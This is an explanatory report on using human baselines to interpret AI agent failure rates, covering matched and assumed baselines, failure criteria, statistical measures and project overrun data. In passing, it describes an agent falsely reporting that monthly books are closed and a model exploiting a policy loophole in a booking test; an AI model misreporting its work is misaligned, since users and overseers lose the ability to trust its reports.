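# Human baselines for failure rates when judging AI agents on real work

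## What a human baseline is and what counts as failure

A human baseline is a measurement of how well people do the same work as an AI system, used to compare the two. It matters most for AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out a job in many steps with little or no human help. Developers often report an agent's results as the percentage of jobs it got right, but this percentage is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose an accounting firm keeps the books of 100 small companies. At the end of March, it gives an agent each company's bank statements, invoices and receipts, and asks it to close each company's monthly accounts by the fifth working day of April. A senior accountant checks the accounts against these documents and finds 60 sets correct.

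Whether the agent's 60 percent success rate is poor depends on how many of the same 100 sets of books the firm's bookkeeper would have closed correctly. If the bookkeeper would have closed 95, the agent's result is poor. If the bookkeeper would have closed 62, the two are about level, and the firm should perhaps check the quality of its clients' receipts. If the bookkeeper would have closed 50, the agent is better. The 60 percent figure doesn't show which case applies, because it measures only the agent's performance.

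### How an evaluation of an agent works

"Agent" has no agreed meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading AI companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition begins "systems where LLMs [large language models] dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The first emphasizes whose work the system does, and the second emphasizes what chooses the steps. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covers both by defining agents as general-purpose AI systems that act independently, use tools and interact with their surroundings to achieve goals. The bookkeeping agent fits this definition because it opens the bank files, matches payments to invoices, posts the entries in the accounting software and stops when it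 has closed the month. A chatbot that answers a bookkeeper's question about one odd invoice does not fit, and a test of its answers would be little evidence of whether it could close a month alone.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lays out the fairly settled vocabulary that engineers use for such tests. A task is a single test with fixed inputs and success criteria. Here, the task is to close one client's accounts for March, the inputs are the client's papers, and the deliverable is the closed accounts. Each attempt at a task is a trial. A grader scores some aspect of the result. It may be a program that checks whether the balances agree, a second AI model working through a list of points, or a person such as the senior accountant. A pass rule then uses the scores to decide whether the trial passes. It may require every check to succeed, a weighted total to reach a threshold,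 or some mixture of the two.

Graders should check the outcome, meaning the state of things when the trial ends, as well as what the agent reports. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, and the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Likewise, a bookkeeping agent has failed if it reports that the March books are closed while eleven payments are still unposted.

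The success rate is the number of trials passed divided by the number attempted. With one trial per client, that is 60 ÷ 100, or 60%. The raw shortfall is 100% minus the success rate, here 40 percentage points. If the 100 clients are a random sample of the clients the agent might serve, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70% because of chance alone. The success rate also measures the AI model together with the software that supplies its tools and passes results back and forth, so the same model could score differently in a different setup.

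Some failures come from flaws in the task. Anthropic recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and which they could pass themselves. In its example of a task that breaks this rule, the instructions ask for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests look for it in one particular place. If the accounting firm required a certain folder layout but never mentioned it, some of the agent's 40 failures would be the firm's fault. The quickest way to find out is to give the same instructions to a few bookkeepers and see whether they fail in the same way.

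### Measured and assumed baselines

The main use of a human baseline is to show whether an agent's score is good or poor, though it also helps find broken tasks. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on AI testing, gives the example of a 10% score, which might be strong or poor depending on what others achieve. It adds that the baseline should be statistically robust. A bookkeeper's failure rate from ten sets of accounts would be much less reliable than an agent's from a hundred.

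A matched baseline is a human baseline with the same tasks, information, grader and failure criterion (the rule for deciding whether a piece of work counts as failed) as the agent. For the accounts, the firm would give the 100 bundles of papers and the agent's instructions to bookkeepers who had not seen the papers before. The same senior accountant would check the results, preferably without knowing who or what had produced them.

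Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a baseline of this kind in *AgenticVBench*, a test of agents on video editing. Human editors received the same footage, brief and list of deliverables as the agents. The researchers changed only the format, turning the machine-readable prompt into a PDF and the file paths into ordinary folders. Three editors did each selected task without seeing one another's work or any agent's, and their submissions went through the same scoring pipeline as the agents'. The median of the three scores was the human result for that task.

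Even this careful match leaves differences between the editors and the agents. The editors worked in normal editing software. Each agent's run ended after 30 minutes, on tasks that take people from half an hour to a week. The editors also came from university film programs, so their scores are much weaker evidence about a professional studio than about editors with similar training. Cao and colleagues therefore call the result a reference for comparable tasks, "not an unconstrained upper bound".

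Human baselines differ in whether people may use AI. Cao and colleagues barred their editors from using AI agents. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems build and improve other agents, let its human participants use Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. Two people who had not written the tasks attempted each one, under conditions matched to the agent's "as closely as practicable". They could question the same simulated business user, had a soft limit of four hours, and faced the same evaluation procedure. A firm whose bookkeeper already works with an AI assistant would learn more from a baseline that allows one.

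An assumed baseline is the human success rate that a reader or a metric takes for granted when nobody has measured one. It is often 100%. Someone who hears that the agent got 40 of 100 sets wrong and pictures a bookkeeper who never gets a month wrong has assumed 100%, probably without noticing. Others assume too low a rate, like a manager who has just spent a year correcting a careless temp's work. The comparison should use the relative shortfall, which is the human success rate minus the agent's. If the bookkeeper closes 62 sets correctly, the agent's relative shortfall is 2 points, while its raw shortfall, measured against 100%, is 40.

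Running a matched test costs money, so a firm may use its records instead. A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a defined group of past cases, called the reference class. If 30 of the firm's last 200 monthly closings needed correction afterwards, the base rate of correction in that class is 15%. But every case belongs to many classes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* illustrates this with its author's chance of living to 80. The author is male, a non-smoker, and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname, and the share of people who reach 80 presumably differs from class to class. Similarly, the firm could count all its closings, only those for clients who take cash, only those by staff in their first year, or only those for the same 100 clients last March. Each count gives a true frequency, and these frequencies may all differ.

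You can't work out which class to use by arithmetic. The encyclopedia's author also belongs to a class made up of himself, the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle and Mount Everest, and half the members of that class are under seven feet tall. A class is useful when its cases resemble the work the agent did. But narrowing the class to improve the resemblance leaves fewer cases, and small classes give coarse rates. When two people attempt a task and each either passes or fails, the human success rate on that task can only be 0, 50 or 100%.

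### One month of accounts, several failure rates

A failure rate needs a definition of failure, which this report has skipped so far by treating a set of accounts as simply right or wrong. Reliability engineers, who study how often equipment breaks down, learned early to distrust that shortcut. O'Reilly's *Understanding Terms and Jargon*, a textbook chapter, defines failure as "non-conformance to some defined performance criterion" and argues that reliability has no meaning until someone defines the failed state. IISE's *Quality Assurance & Reliability*, a glossary from the Institute of Industrial and Systems Engineers, gives specified limits for acceptability as an example of a failure criterion. It expresses failure rates per unit of use, such as hours, miles or cycles. For an agent, the natural unit is the job, here one client's accounts for one month.

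More detail about the invented month shows how much the failure rate depends on the criterion. Five of the 100 sets never arrived. Of the 95 that did, 12 were late and 35 contained an error, including 7 that were both late and wrong. Clients sent back 15 sets: 12 that contained errors, and 3 that were correct and on time but in a layout the client could not use. In the table below, a set that never arrived counts as a failure under every criterion.

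| Failure criterion | Sets that fail | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not delivered | 5 missing | 5% |
| Not delivered on time | 5 missing, 12 late | 17% |
| Rejected by the client or missing | 5 missing, 15 sent back | 20% |
| Not delivered free of error | 5 missing, 35 with an error | 40% |
| Any of the above | 5 missing, 35 with an error, 5 correct but late, 3 correct but sent back | 48% |

The agent's work is the same in every row. The headline figure of 60% comes from the error criterion, which ignores lateness. Client acceptance is a different test, since clients accepted 23 sets that contained errors and sent back 3 that did not. The 20% rejection rate is more relevant to a firm worried about losing customers, and the 40% error rate to one worried about a tax inspection.

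Comparisons mislead when the two sides use different rows. Suppose the firm's files show that clients sent back 10% of the bookkeeper's accounts last year, and that none went missing. The agent looks four times as bad if that figure is compared with its 40% failure rate. But the files record only the clients' verdicts, and by that measure the agent fails 20% of the time, or twice as often as the bookkeeper. Nobody checked the bookkeeper's accepted accounts afterward, so it is unknown how many contained errors. NAAIMES advises evaluators to keep scoring criteria and graders the same across the AI systems they compare, so that a gap reflects the outputs rather than how they were judged. The same reasoning applies when one of the workers is a person.

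A criterion can also fail work that a customer would prefer. Anthropic reports that one of its models, given a flight-booking problem, found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better solution. The test as written counted this as a failure. Under a matched baseline, a human clerk who found the same loophole would also have failed, so the comparison would at least have been fair.

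Errors also differ in severity. In the 40% row, either a mistyped stationery receipt or a missing payroll run makes the agent fail one set. Electropedia (2017), an online dictionary of electrotechnical terms, allows failures to be graded from insignificant to catastrophic. A single pass rate doesn't show these differences for either agents or bookkeepers.

### Three questions about the same score

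People use a figure like 60% to try to answer at least three questions, including whether the agent can do the work at all, whether it is as good as the people who do the work now, and whether it is good enough to rely on. They often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

Educational testing went through a similar confusion. James Popham, in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), describes a spelling test drawn from a list of 250 hard words. A pupil who spells 90% of the test correctly has mastered roughly 90% of the list. The same pupil could be at the 98th percentile or the 30th, depending on how everyone else did. In 1963 the psychologist Robert Glaser named the first kind of interpretation criterion-referenced, in contrast to norm-referenced interpretation, which ranks people against one another. Popham objects that educators later applied these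 labels to tests, when the labels properly describe what someone infers from a score. One test can support both inferences, and so can one month of accounts.

We don't need a human failure rate to tell whether the agent can do the work, because it produced sixty correct sets of accounts. If it had produced none, a human attempt would have been useful only to show that the papers contained enough information to close the month, and a single correct set from anyone would be enough to show that.

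We need a human failure rate to tell whether the agent is as good as the people who do the work now. A matched baseline gives the most direct answer, while a base rate from the firm's files gives a rougher one that is subject to all the doubts about reference classes and criteria.

Whether the agent is good enough to rely on depends first on what a wrong set of accounts costs and who would catch it. For this reason, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) treat reliability as separate from capability in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They point out that an average success rate does not show whether an agent fails predictably on certain tasks or just as often at random. If the bookkeeping agent's errors all fell on clients with foreign-currency accounts, the firm could send those clients to a person and trust the rest, but if the errors could fall anywhere, someone would have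 to check all 100 sets. Rabanser and colleagues look to fields such as aviation, where the American regulator works to a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, regardless of how well the average worker performs.

The human failure rate still matters when a firm decides whether to rely on an agent, because someone has to close the accounts and the alternative is the firm's current bookkeeper. But an agent that matches the bookkeeper may not be good enough. If both get four sets of accounts in ten wrong, the firm has a problem whichever it picks. An agent that fails much more often than the bookkeeper may be adequate for first drafts that a person will check.

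Leaving out the human failure rate can make an agent's shortfall relative to people look larger or smaller than it is. The direction of the error depends on how often people actually fail at the work, what rate readers assume instead, and whether the same criterion and the same grader were applied to both.

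## How the assumed human rate changes an agent's apparent shortfall

The error that comes from a wrong assumed baseline is easy to calculate. Let *a* be the agent's success rate, *h* the human success rate from a matched baseline, and *b* the assumed baseline. The reader sees an apparent shortfall of *b* − *a*, while the relative shortfall is *h* − *a*. The reader's error is the gap between the two:

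(*b* − *a*) − (*h* − *a*) = *b* − *h*

The agent's success rate cancels out, so a wrong *b* shifts the apparent shortfall by the same number of points whether the agent is strong or weak. It can change whether an agent looks better than a person, but not which of two agents looks better or how many points a new version has gained.

### Assuming too much and assuming too little

If the reader assumes a human success rate of 100%, the error is 1 − *h*, the human failure rate. Suppose the accounting firm tries a cheaper agent that closes 50 of 100 sets of accounts correctly, and bookkeepers in a matched test close 70. A partner who assumes bookkeepers would close all 100 correctly sees a shortfall of 50 points. The relative shortfall is 20 points, and the other 30 are the bookkeepers' failure rate.

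A second partner has been reading about troubled large software projects and remembers that about 40% of them succeed. Against that figure, the agent looks 10 points ahead, when it is really 20 points behind. The shortfall looks too small whenever *b* is below *h*.

Both partners are wrong by 30 points, but only the second is wrong about whether the agent or the bookkeepers did better. This mistake occurs whenever *a* lies between *b* and *h*. The first partner could make it too on harder work. If the bookkeepers had closed only 40 sets, the agent would be 10 points ahead of them but still look 50 points short of perfection.

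In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) informally polled radiology staff at a Danish hospital's morning meeting on how often people and AI models may make mistakes when reporting on knee osteoarthritis. The 44 people in the analysis accepted an average error rate of 11.3% from people and 6.8% from AI. Earlier research had found error rates of 10–14% for people on a similar task and 13% for the algorithm the hospital was using. The algorithm's error rate was therefore about 6 points higher than staff would accept from AI, but somewhere between 3 points higher and 1 point lower than the human rate. The rate staff accepted from people was already close to the measured human rate, so telling them the measured rate would probably not have done much to change the stricter standard they set for AI.

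In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, most participants expected AI in health care to make no mistakes but forgave radiologists' mistakes because to err is human. Two of them explained that an AI system's mistakes could be systematic, whereas one radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited harm. That is a fair argument for holding AI to a stricter standard than the human rate, but it doesn't change what the human rate is.

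Published comparisons often err the other way, by setting *b* too low. In *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, Collins (2024) re-examined data from a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, in which raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers to medical questions good or very good, against 22% of physicians' answers. The physicians were replying to strangers on Reddit, and their answers averaged 52 words, compared with 211 for ChatGPT's. The 22% comes from physicians on Reddit and is probably far too low a *b* for physicians in a clinic. Collins observes that people debating whether AI should replace human judgment tend to picture an ideal physician, while the people in benchmarks are whoever was available.

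The choice of people affects the human baseline even when everything else matches. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends testing people under the same conditions as the AI system and using a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits a test of general mental abilities, but it would set a very low standard for monthly accounts, since most adults have never closed a set of books.

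The choice of *b* can greatly change how agents compare with people, as a dispute over time horizons shows. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI agents, defines an agent's time horizon as the amount of human labor it can replace with a 50% success rate. This 50% bar is the same for tasks of any length. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an essay that reanalyzes METR's data, replaces the fixed bar with the success rate of the human testers, which falls as tasks get longer. By the essay's figures, the testers' success rate fell to 50% on tasks of 98 minutes, while that of GPT-5, a 2025 model, fell to 50% at 137 minutes. The maximum task length at which leading models beat the testers doubled every 1.9 months, while the fixed-bar horizon doubled every 6.8 months.

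The testers had weak incentives to finish long tasks, so their measured success rate of 22% on 16-hour tasks may be too low. At that rate, Claude Opus 4.5 beats people on tasks of up to 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. When the essay instead assumes a human rate of 50% on 16-hour tasks and leaves the model's results unchanged, the model beats people only on tasks of up to 36 minutes. The essay warns against taking the larger number seriously, because the fitted curves for the model and the testers are almost parallel, so a small change in either slope moves their crossing point a long way.

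### Points and ratios

So far the error has been in percentage points, which can hide a serious problem when people rarely fail. Suppose the firm also has an agent enter payroll payments, and it gets 90% of them right while people get 99.9% right. The table compares this with two versions of the monthly accounts.

| Work | People succeed (*h*) | Agent succeeds (*a*) | Difference (*h* − *a*) | Ratio of successes (*a*/*h*) | Ratio of failures (1 − *a*)/(1 − *h*) |
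|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts, cheaper agent | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 0.71 | 1.7 |
| Accounts, better agent | 70% | 60.1% | 9.9 points | 0.86 | 1.3 |
| Payroll payments | 99.9% | 90% | 9.9 points | 0.90 | 100 |

The last two rows have the same difference, but the payroll agent fails a hundred times as often as a person. In 1,000 payments, people would get one wrong and the agent 100. A manager who assumes that people get 95% of payments right would think the agent fails only twice as often. That assumption is only 4.9 points too low, but it overstates the human failure rate by a factor of 50.

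A reader who assumes people never fail gets close to the right difference here, 10 percentage points instead of 9.9, but can't calculate the ratio of failures because that would mean dividing by zero. Cochrane, which publishes the standard handbook for reviewing medical trials, makes the same point about trials in which nobody in the comparison group has the event. It also warns against interpreting a difference without the underlying rate, because a rise from 58% to 60% may be trivial, while a rise from 1% to 3% may matter a great deal.

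The difference between the agent's and human failure rates is the right measure for counting consequences. Multiplying it by the number of jobs gives the extra failures, which you can weigh against what the agent saves. The ratio of the failure rates is better when failures are rare and expensive, or when the checks on the work can only handle failures at the human rate. For example, 100 wrong payments a month would overwhelm a payroll clerk who normally corrects one. But the ratio can't exceed 1/(1 − *h*), where *h* is the human success rate. If people fail 30% of the time, even an agent that always fails has a ratio of only 3.3, so the ratio can make a hopeless agent on hard work look better than a decent one on easy work.

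The ratio of successes suits work where failures are easy to discard and the value comes from the successes, such as searching for sales leads. A ratio of 0.71 means 71 usable results for every 100 that people would produce from the same number of attempts. The ratio is a poor measure for payroll, where it barely changes.

The two ratios can even give different answers about where an agent is weakest. Suppose people succeed at 90% of invoices and 50% of tax queries, and the agent at 80% and 40%. The ratio of success rates makes the agent look worse on tax queries (0.80 against 0.89), while the ratio of failure rates makes it look worse on invoices (2.0 against 1.2). The difference is 10 points for both tasks. *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* (2021) describes the same conflict in medical statistics, and notes that the odds ratio, like the difference, avoids it. Odds are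 failures divided by successes. The cheaper accounts agent fails 50% of the time and the bookkeepers 30%, so their odds are 1 and about 0.43, a ratio of 2.3. People read this as "fails 2.3 times as often", but the agent fails 1.7 times as often.

Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, revives a 1958 proposal by the biostatistician Mindel Sheps to let the direction of the effect decide which rate to compare. A harmful change is measured by the share of successes it destroys, and a beneficial change by the share of failures it prevents. Replacing the bookkeepers with the cheaper agent does harm, so the measure is 1 − *a*/*h*, or 29% of the bookkeepers' successes lost. This reading holds only if a harmful change never turns a failure into a success. An insecticide rarely saves an insect (entomologists have used an equivalent formula since 1925), but an agent may well close some accounts that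 the bookkeepers could not. With success rates of 50% for the agent and 70% for the bookkeepers on the same 100 sets, the number that the bookkeepers get right and the agent gets wrong could be anything from 20 to 50, and only a set-by-set comparison can narrow that range.

### When failures drop out of the human record

A firm can arrive at *b* = 100% without assuming it. Suppose people attempt *N* jobs and succeed at *hN* of them. If the human standard includes only accepted work, it contains *hN* pieces, all of them successes, so the apparent human rate is *hN*/*hN* = 100% whatever the true rate *h* is. A trade in which people fail 5% of the time gets the same standard as one in which they fail 60% of the time, and the agent's shortfall looks too large by 1 − *h*. This selection on success is a risk wherever evaluators use finished professional work as the standard, and it is harder to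 notice than a plain guess because every piece of human work in the comparison is real.

Most records are less tidy and keep some of the failures. If a failed job is *r* times as likely to enter the record as a successful one, the apparent human rate is

*b* = *h* / (*h* + *r*(1 − *h*))

With *h* = 70%, a record that keeps failures a fifth as often as successes (*r* = 0.2) gives *b* = 92%. At *r* = 1 the record is fair and *b* = *h*. When *r* exceeds 1, as it might in a file of complaints or a newspaper's archive of project disasters, *b* falls below *h*. At *r* = 3.5, the true 70% looks like 40%, the second partner's figure.

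Taking the best of several human attempts is a milder form of the same selection. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design and interpret experiments, has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt as the expert baseline. On pass-or-fail work, if humans succeed at a rate of *h* per attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*k*. A human rate of 70% becomes 91% with two attempts and 97% with three. The rise would be smaller in practice because experts tend to fail the same tasks. The best attempt is a reasonable standard for testing whether AI can beat experts at their best, but a report that compares it with an agent's single attempt should say so.

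Counting only successful attempts can also distort estimates of how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced time horizons, based its estimates on successful attempts only, and people succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts (51%) at the longer tasks. METR explains that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, but accepts that its estimates would have been higher if it had treated failed attempts of several hours as a sign of longer tasks. Higher estimates would have given the agents longer time horizons. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) later adjusted task lengths for the human success rate where one was available.

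### Easy and hard jobs in different proportions

Comparing two accurate success rates can still be misleading if they come from different mixes of work. Suppose the firm starts, as a sensible manager would, by giving the better of its agents mostly simple clients and leaving most of the messy ones to its bookkeepers.

| | Simple clients | Messy clients | All clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 68 of 80 (85%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 76 of 100 (76%) |
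| Bookkeepers | 19 of 20 (95%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 67 of 100 (67%) |

The agent trails the bookkeepers by 10 points on simple clients and 20 points on messy ones, but leads by 9 points overall. On the agent's mix of 80% simple and 20% messy clients, the bookkeepers would have succeeded 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88% of the time, so *h* is 88% and the relative shortfall is 12 points. Using the bookkeepers' overall rate of 67% as *b* gives an error of −21 points.

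Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) gives a case from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when Italy had a higher fatality rate than China overall but a lower one in every age group. The cure is to give both sides the same mix. If *w* is the share of simple clients for both, then

*h* − *a* = *w*(*h*₁ − *a*₁) + (1 − *w*)(*h*₂ − *a*₂)

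where 1 marks simple clients and 2 marks messy ones. If people are ahead on both kinds, both terms are positive, and no choice of *w* can put the agent ahead. Even with unequal mixes, a reversal requires some overlap: here the agent's rate on simple clients (85%) is above the bookkeepers' rate on messy ones (60%). The encyclopedia cites simulations in which reversals turn up at most about 3% of the time. But those simulations draw their numbers at random, and managers don't hand out work at random.

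Even when a person and an agent are judged on the same mix of tasks, the choice of mix can change which one fails less often, because each may be better at a different kind of task. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) compares two older language models on following formatting instructions. Llama 2 passes 88% of easy questions and 36% of hard ones, while Mistral passes 80% and 45%. Llama 2 has the higher overall pass rate if more than about 53% of the questions are easy, and Mistral does if fewer are. The same arithmetic applies to a person and an agent, so the mix should match the jobs the agent would take over.

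Benchmarks usually have a different mix of tasks from ordinary work. METR says that it, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in a year or two. Comparing an agent's score on such tasks with people's record on ordinary work will probably exaggerate the agent's shortfall. METR (2026) also reports that the choice of tasks often leaves a time horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

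### What fifty human attempts can tell you

Even a matched baseline is an estimate of *h*, and often a rough one. If bookkeepers succeed at 35 of 50 attempts, the estimate is 70%. Its standard error, the typical distance between such an estimate and the true rate, is √(*h*(1 − *h*)/*n*) = √(0.7 × 0.3/50), or about 6.5 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side, from 57% to 83%.

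That method is unreliable for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated results and found that, even with 100 attempts, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a formula designed for success rates. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail results. For 35 successes in 50 attempts, the Wilson interval is 56% to 81%.

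Across this range, if the agent's 50% success rate were known exactly, it could fall 6 to 31 points short of the bookkeepers and fail 1.1 to 2.6 times as often. If the agent's rate also came from 50 separate attempts, the range for the ratio would widen to roughly 1.0 to 2.8, so the agent might be about level with the bookkeepers.

The comparison is more precise if the agent and the bookkeepers do the same 50 tasks, because the analysis can then use the difference on each task. Suppose the bookkeepers succeed at 35 tasks and the agent succeeds at 25 of those 35. The standard error of the 20-point difference falls from 9.6 points to 5.7. However, 50 attempts by five bookkeepers provide less information than 50 attempts by 50 bookkeepers, because one careless person can affect ten results. Bowyer and colleagues find that the usual correction for this kind of clustering also fails in small samples.

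Rare failures are much harder to estimate. If people get 99.9% of payroll payments right, 50 attempts will contain no failures about 95% of the time. The usual confidence interval for the success rate then shrinks to a single point at 100%, which is absurd. The Wilson interval for the human failure rate runs from 0% to 7%, so an agent that fails 10% of the time might fail 1.4 times as often as people or thousands of times as often. In the other 5% of cases, the sample usually contains one failure, which gives an estimated human failure rate of 2%. The agent then appears to fail 5 times as often as people, when it really fails 100 times as often.

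More attempts make the measured failure rate more precise, but only slowly. METR estimates that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each task length. To be fairly confident that people fail less than once in 1,000, you would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. The tasks would also have to be nearly flawless. If 2% of the payroll tasks were broken so that nobody could pass, people would appear to fail 2.1% of the time and the agent 11.8%, so a hundredfold gap would look less than sixfold.

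### Checking for each kind of error

Several of these errors can affect one comparison, and they may cancel out. A firm might compare its agent with accepted human work, which raises *b*, and also use the bookkeepers' messiest clients, which lowers it. The result could be about right by luck, so it is safer to check each condition separately.

| Condition to check | Effect on the agent's apparent shortfall |
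|---|---|
| The reader assumes 100%, and people often fail at this work | Too large, by 1 − *h* |
| The human record leaves out failed or rejected work | Too large, by up to 1 − *h* |
| The human score is the best of several attempts, and the agent's is not | Too large |
| People's work faced a more lenient failure criterion or grader | Too large |
| The agent's tasks are harder than those behind the human rate | Too large |
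| The human rate comes from complaints, disasters or harder work | Too small |
| The people tested were less skilled or less motivated than those who do the job | Too small |
| People almost never fail, and the reader assumes ordinary carelessness | Slightly too small in points, and far too small as a ratio of failures |
| The human rate rests on a few dozen attempts | Could be either, and the ratio of failures is especially uncertain |

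## How often human projects fail, run late or exceed their budgets

Project statistics are one source of a more realistic baseline than 100% success. Organizations that pay for railways and computer systems usually record their expected and actual spending, so researchers can compare the two. Published failure rates range from 9% to 99.5%. Some of that range reflects real differences between kinds of work, but much of it comes from differing definitions of failure.

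### Large projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher at Oxford, has built the best-known collection of these records. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a review of the book he wrote with the journalist Dan Gardner, describes a collection of more than 16,000 projects from over 20 fields and 136 countries, going back to 1910. It includes Olympic Games, nuclear power stations and NASA's James Webb Space Telescope, which went 450% over budget. Of the projects, 91.5% went over budget, over schedule or both. Flyvbjerg writes in *Only 8.5% of projects meet or exceed their time and budget* that only 0.5% kept to budget and schedule and delivered the promised benefits.

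Lateness accounts for a lot of the 91.5%. In *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023), Gardner reports that just under half of the projects came in on budget. In the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026), Flyvbjerg's colleague Alexander Budzier gives similar figures for more than 22,000 projects: 50% kept to budget, 8% kept to both budget and schedule, and 0.5% did both and delivered their benefits. So of every 50 projects that kept to budget, 42 were late. The failure rate in this data set is 50%, 92% or 99.5%, depending on whether success means keeping to budget, keeping to both budget and schedule, or doing both and delivering the benefits.

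All three criteria test whether a project met its planners' promises, not whether it was worth doing. Budzier's example is the Sydney Opera House, which opened very late and far over budget but is now one of the most recognizable buildings in the world. Conversely, a German supermarket company launched a new accounting system on schedule for half a billion euros. The system won awards, but a new chief executive scrapped it 15 months after the launch because it didn't suit the company.

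### Typical and average overruns

A cost overrun is the amount by which a project's actual cost exceeds the budget set at a stated decision point, usually given as a percentage. The average overrun can be very different from that of an ordinary project. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, found an average overrun of 27% across 1,471 IT projects. One project in six overran by 200% on average. Those projects alone add about 33 percentage points (200 ÷ 6) to the average, which is more than the full 27, so the other five-sixths must have come in about 8% under budget on average. A manager who planned for a 27% overrun would have set aside too much for most projects and far too little for the one in six.

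The median, the middle value when projects are ranked by overrun, is much less sensitive to extreme cases than the mean. In *Overspend?*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2012) studied 1,355 public-sector IT projects with an average budget of $130 million and an average duration of 35 months. The typical project had no cost overrun and took 24% longer than planned. But 18% went more than 25% over budget, and the median overrun among those was 130%.

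Even the reassuring zero needs careful interpretation, because Budzier and Flyvbjerg also report that about half of the projects had their budgets cut, by an average of 75%. A project that loses three-quarters of its money will probably finish under its original budget, and so count as a success if judged on cost alone, but it will probably also deliver much less than planned.

The largest of these IT studies, *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022), covers 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014, with both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. Overruns and underruns were about equally common. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, but the mean ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.8, an average overrun of 80%. One project budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000, which alone adds 6 percentage points to the sample's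 average overrun.

The big overruns in this sample follow a power law, which means that each time the size of the overrun doubles, the share of projects beyond it falls by the same factor. For projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the fitted curve is

share that cost more than *x* times the estimate = (*x*/2)^−1.3

About 41% of the projects that cost more than double their estimate therefore cost more than four times the estimate, and about 5% cost more than 20 times. If costs instead followed a bell curve centered on the budget, and one project in 40 cost more than double, fewer than one in 100 million would cost more than four times the budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that large overruns occur because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a problem in one part causes problems in others. They showed in a computer simulation that this could produce such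 a pattern of overruns.

*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026) then compared IT with 22 other types of project and found that IT had the fattest tail, meaning that extreme overruns become rare more slowly than in any other type. According to Percival's summary of the paper, *When IT Projects Go Wild*, the exponent for IT is 0.92, compared with an equivalent of 1.3 in the earlier study. When this exponent is 1 or less, the fitted curve has an infinite mean. Actual overruns are finite, but their average tends to keep rising as researchers add more projects, and the average of past projects is a poor guide to the next one.

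Yet IT is one of the better project types by the share that go over budget, although its largest overruns are very costly. Percival reports that 41% of the 5,360 IT projects in the comparison went over budget, against 97% of nuclear power projects and every Olympic Games. Only 18% of the IT projects went more than 50% over, but those overran by 453% on average.

You can't calculate a failure rate from an average overrun. If nine projects finish on budget and a tenth costs five times its budget, the average overrun is 40% and the failure rate is 10%. If all ten go 40% over, the average is the same but the failure rate is 100%. To compare an agent's failure rate with these records, you need the share of projects that exceeded a stated limit.

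The records are also incomplete, so the true rate of problems is probably higher than the published one, though nobody knows by how much. The 2022 study left out terminated projects because organizations rarely track their final costs. Of the 367 firms that the researchers approached, 29 supplied data, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect that firms willing to share their records perform better than the others.

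### The argument over transport projects

The harshest criticism of Flyvbjerg's work concerns an earlier, smaller sample of 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. *How Planners Deal with Uncomfortable Knowledge* (2013) reports that nine in ten of them cost more than planned, with average overruns of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. The original study concluded that the estimates used to decide whether to build were systematically misleading, and attributed this to planners' optimism and to deliberate deception.

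Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, attack the study's methods and conclusions, and argue that error and lying are not the only possible explanations for overruns. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) describes two camps that Love and others see in the debate. One attributes overruns to changes in a project's scope as it develops. The other, led by Flyvbjerg, attributes them to psychology and strategy. Love is closer to the first camp, and puts more weight on the project's content and less on its planners' behavior.

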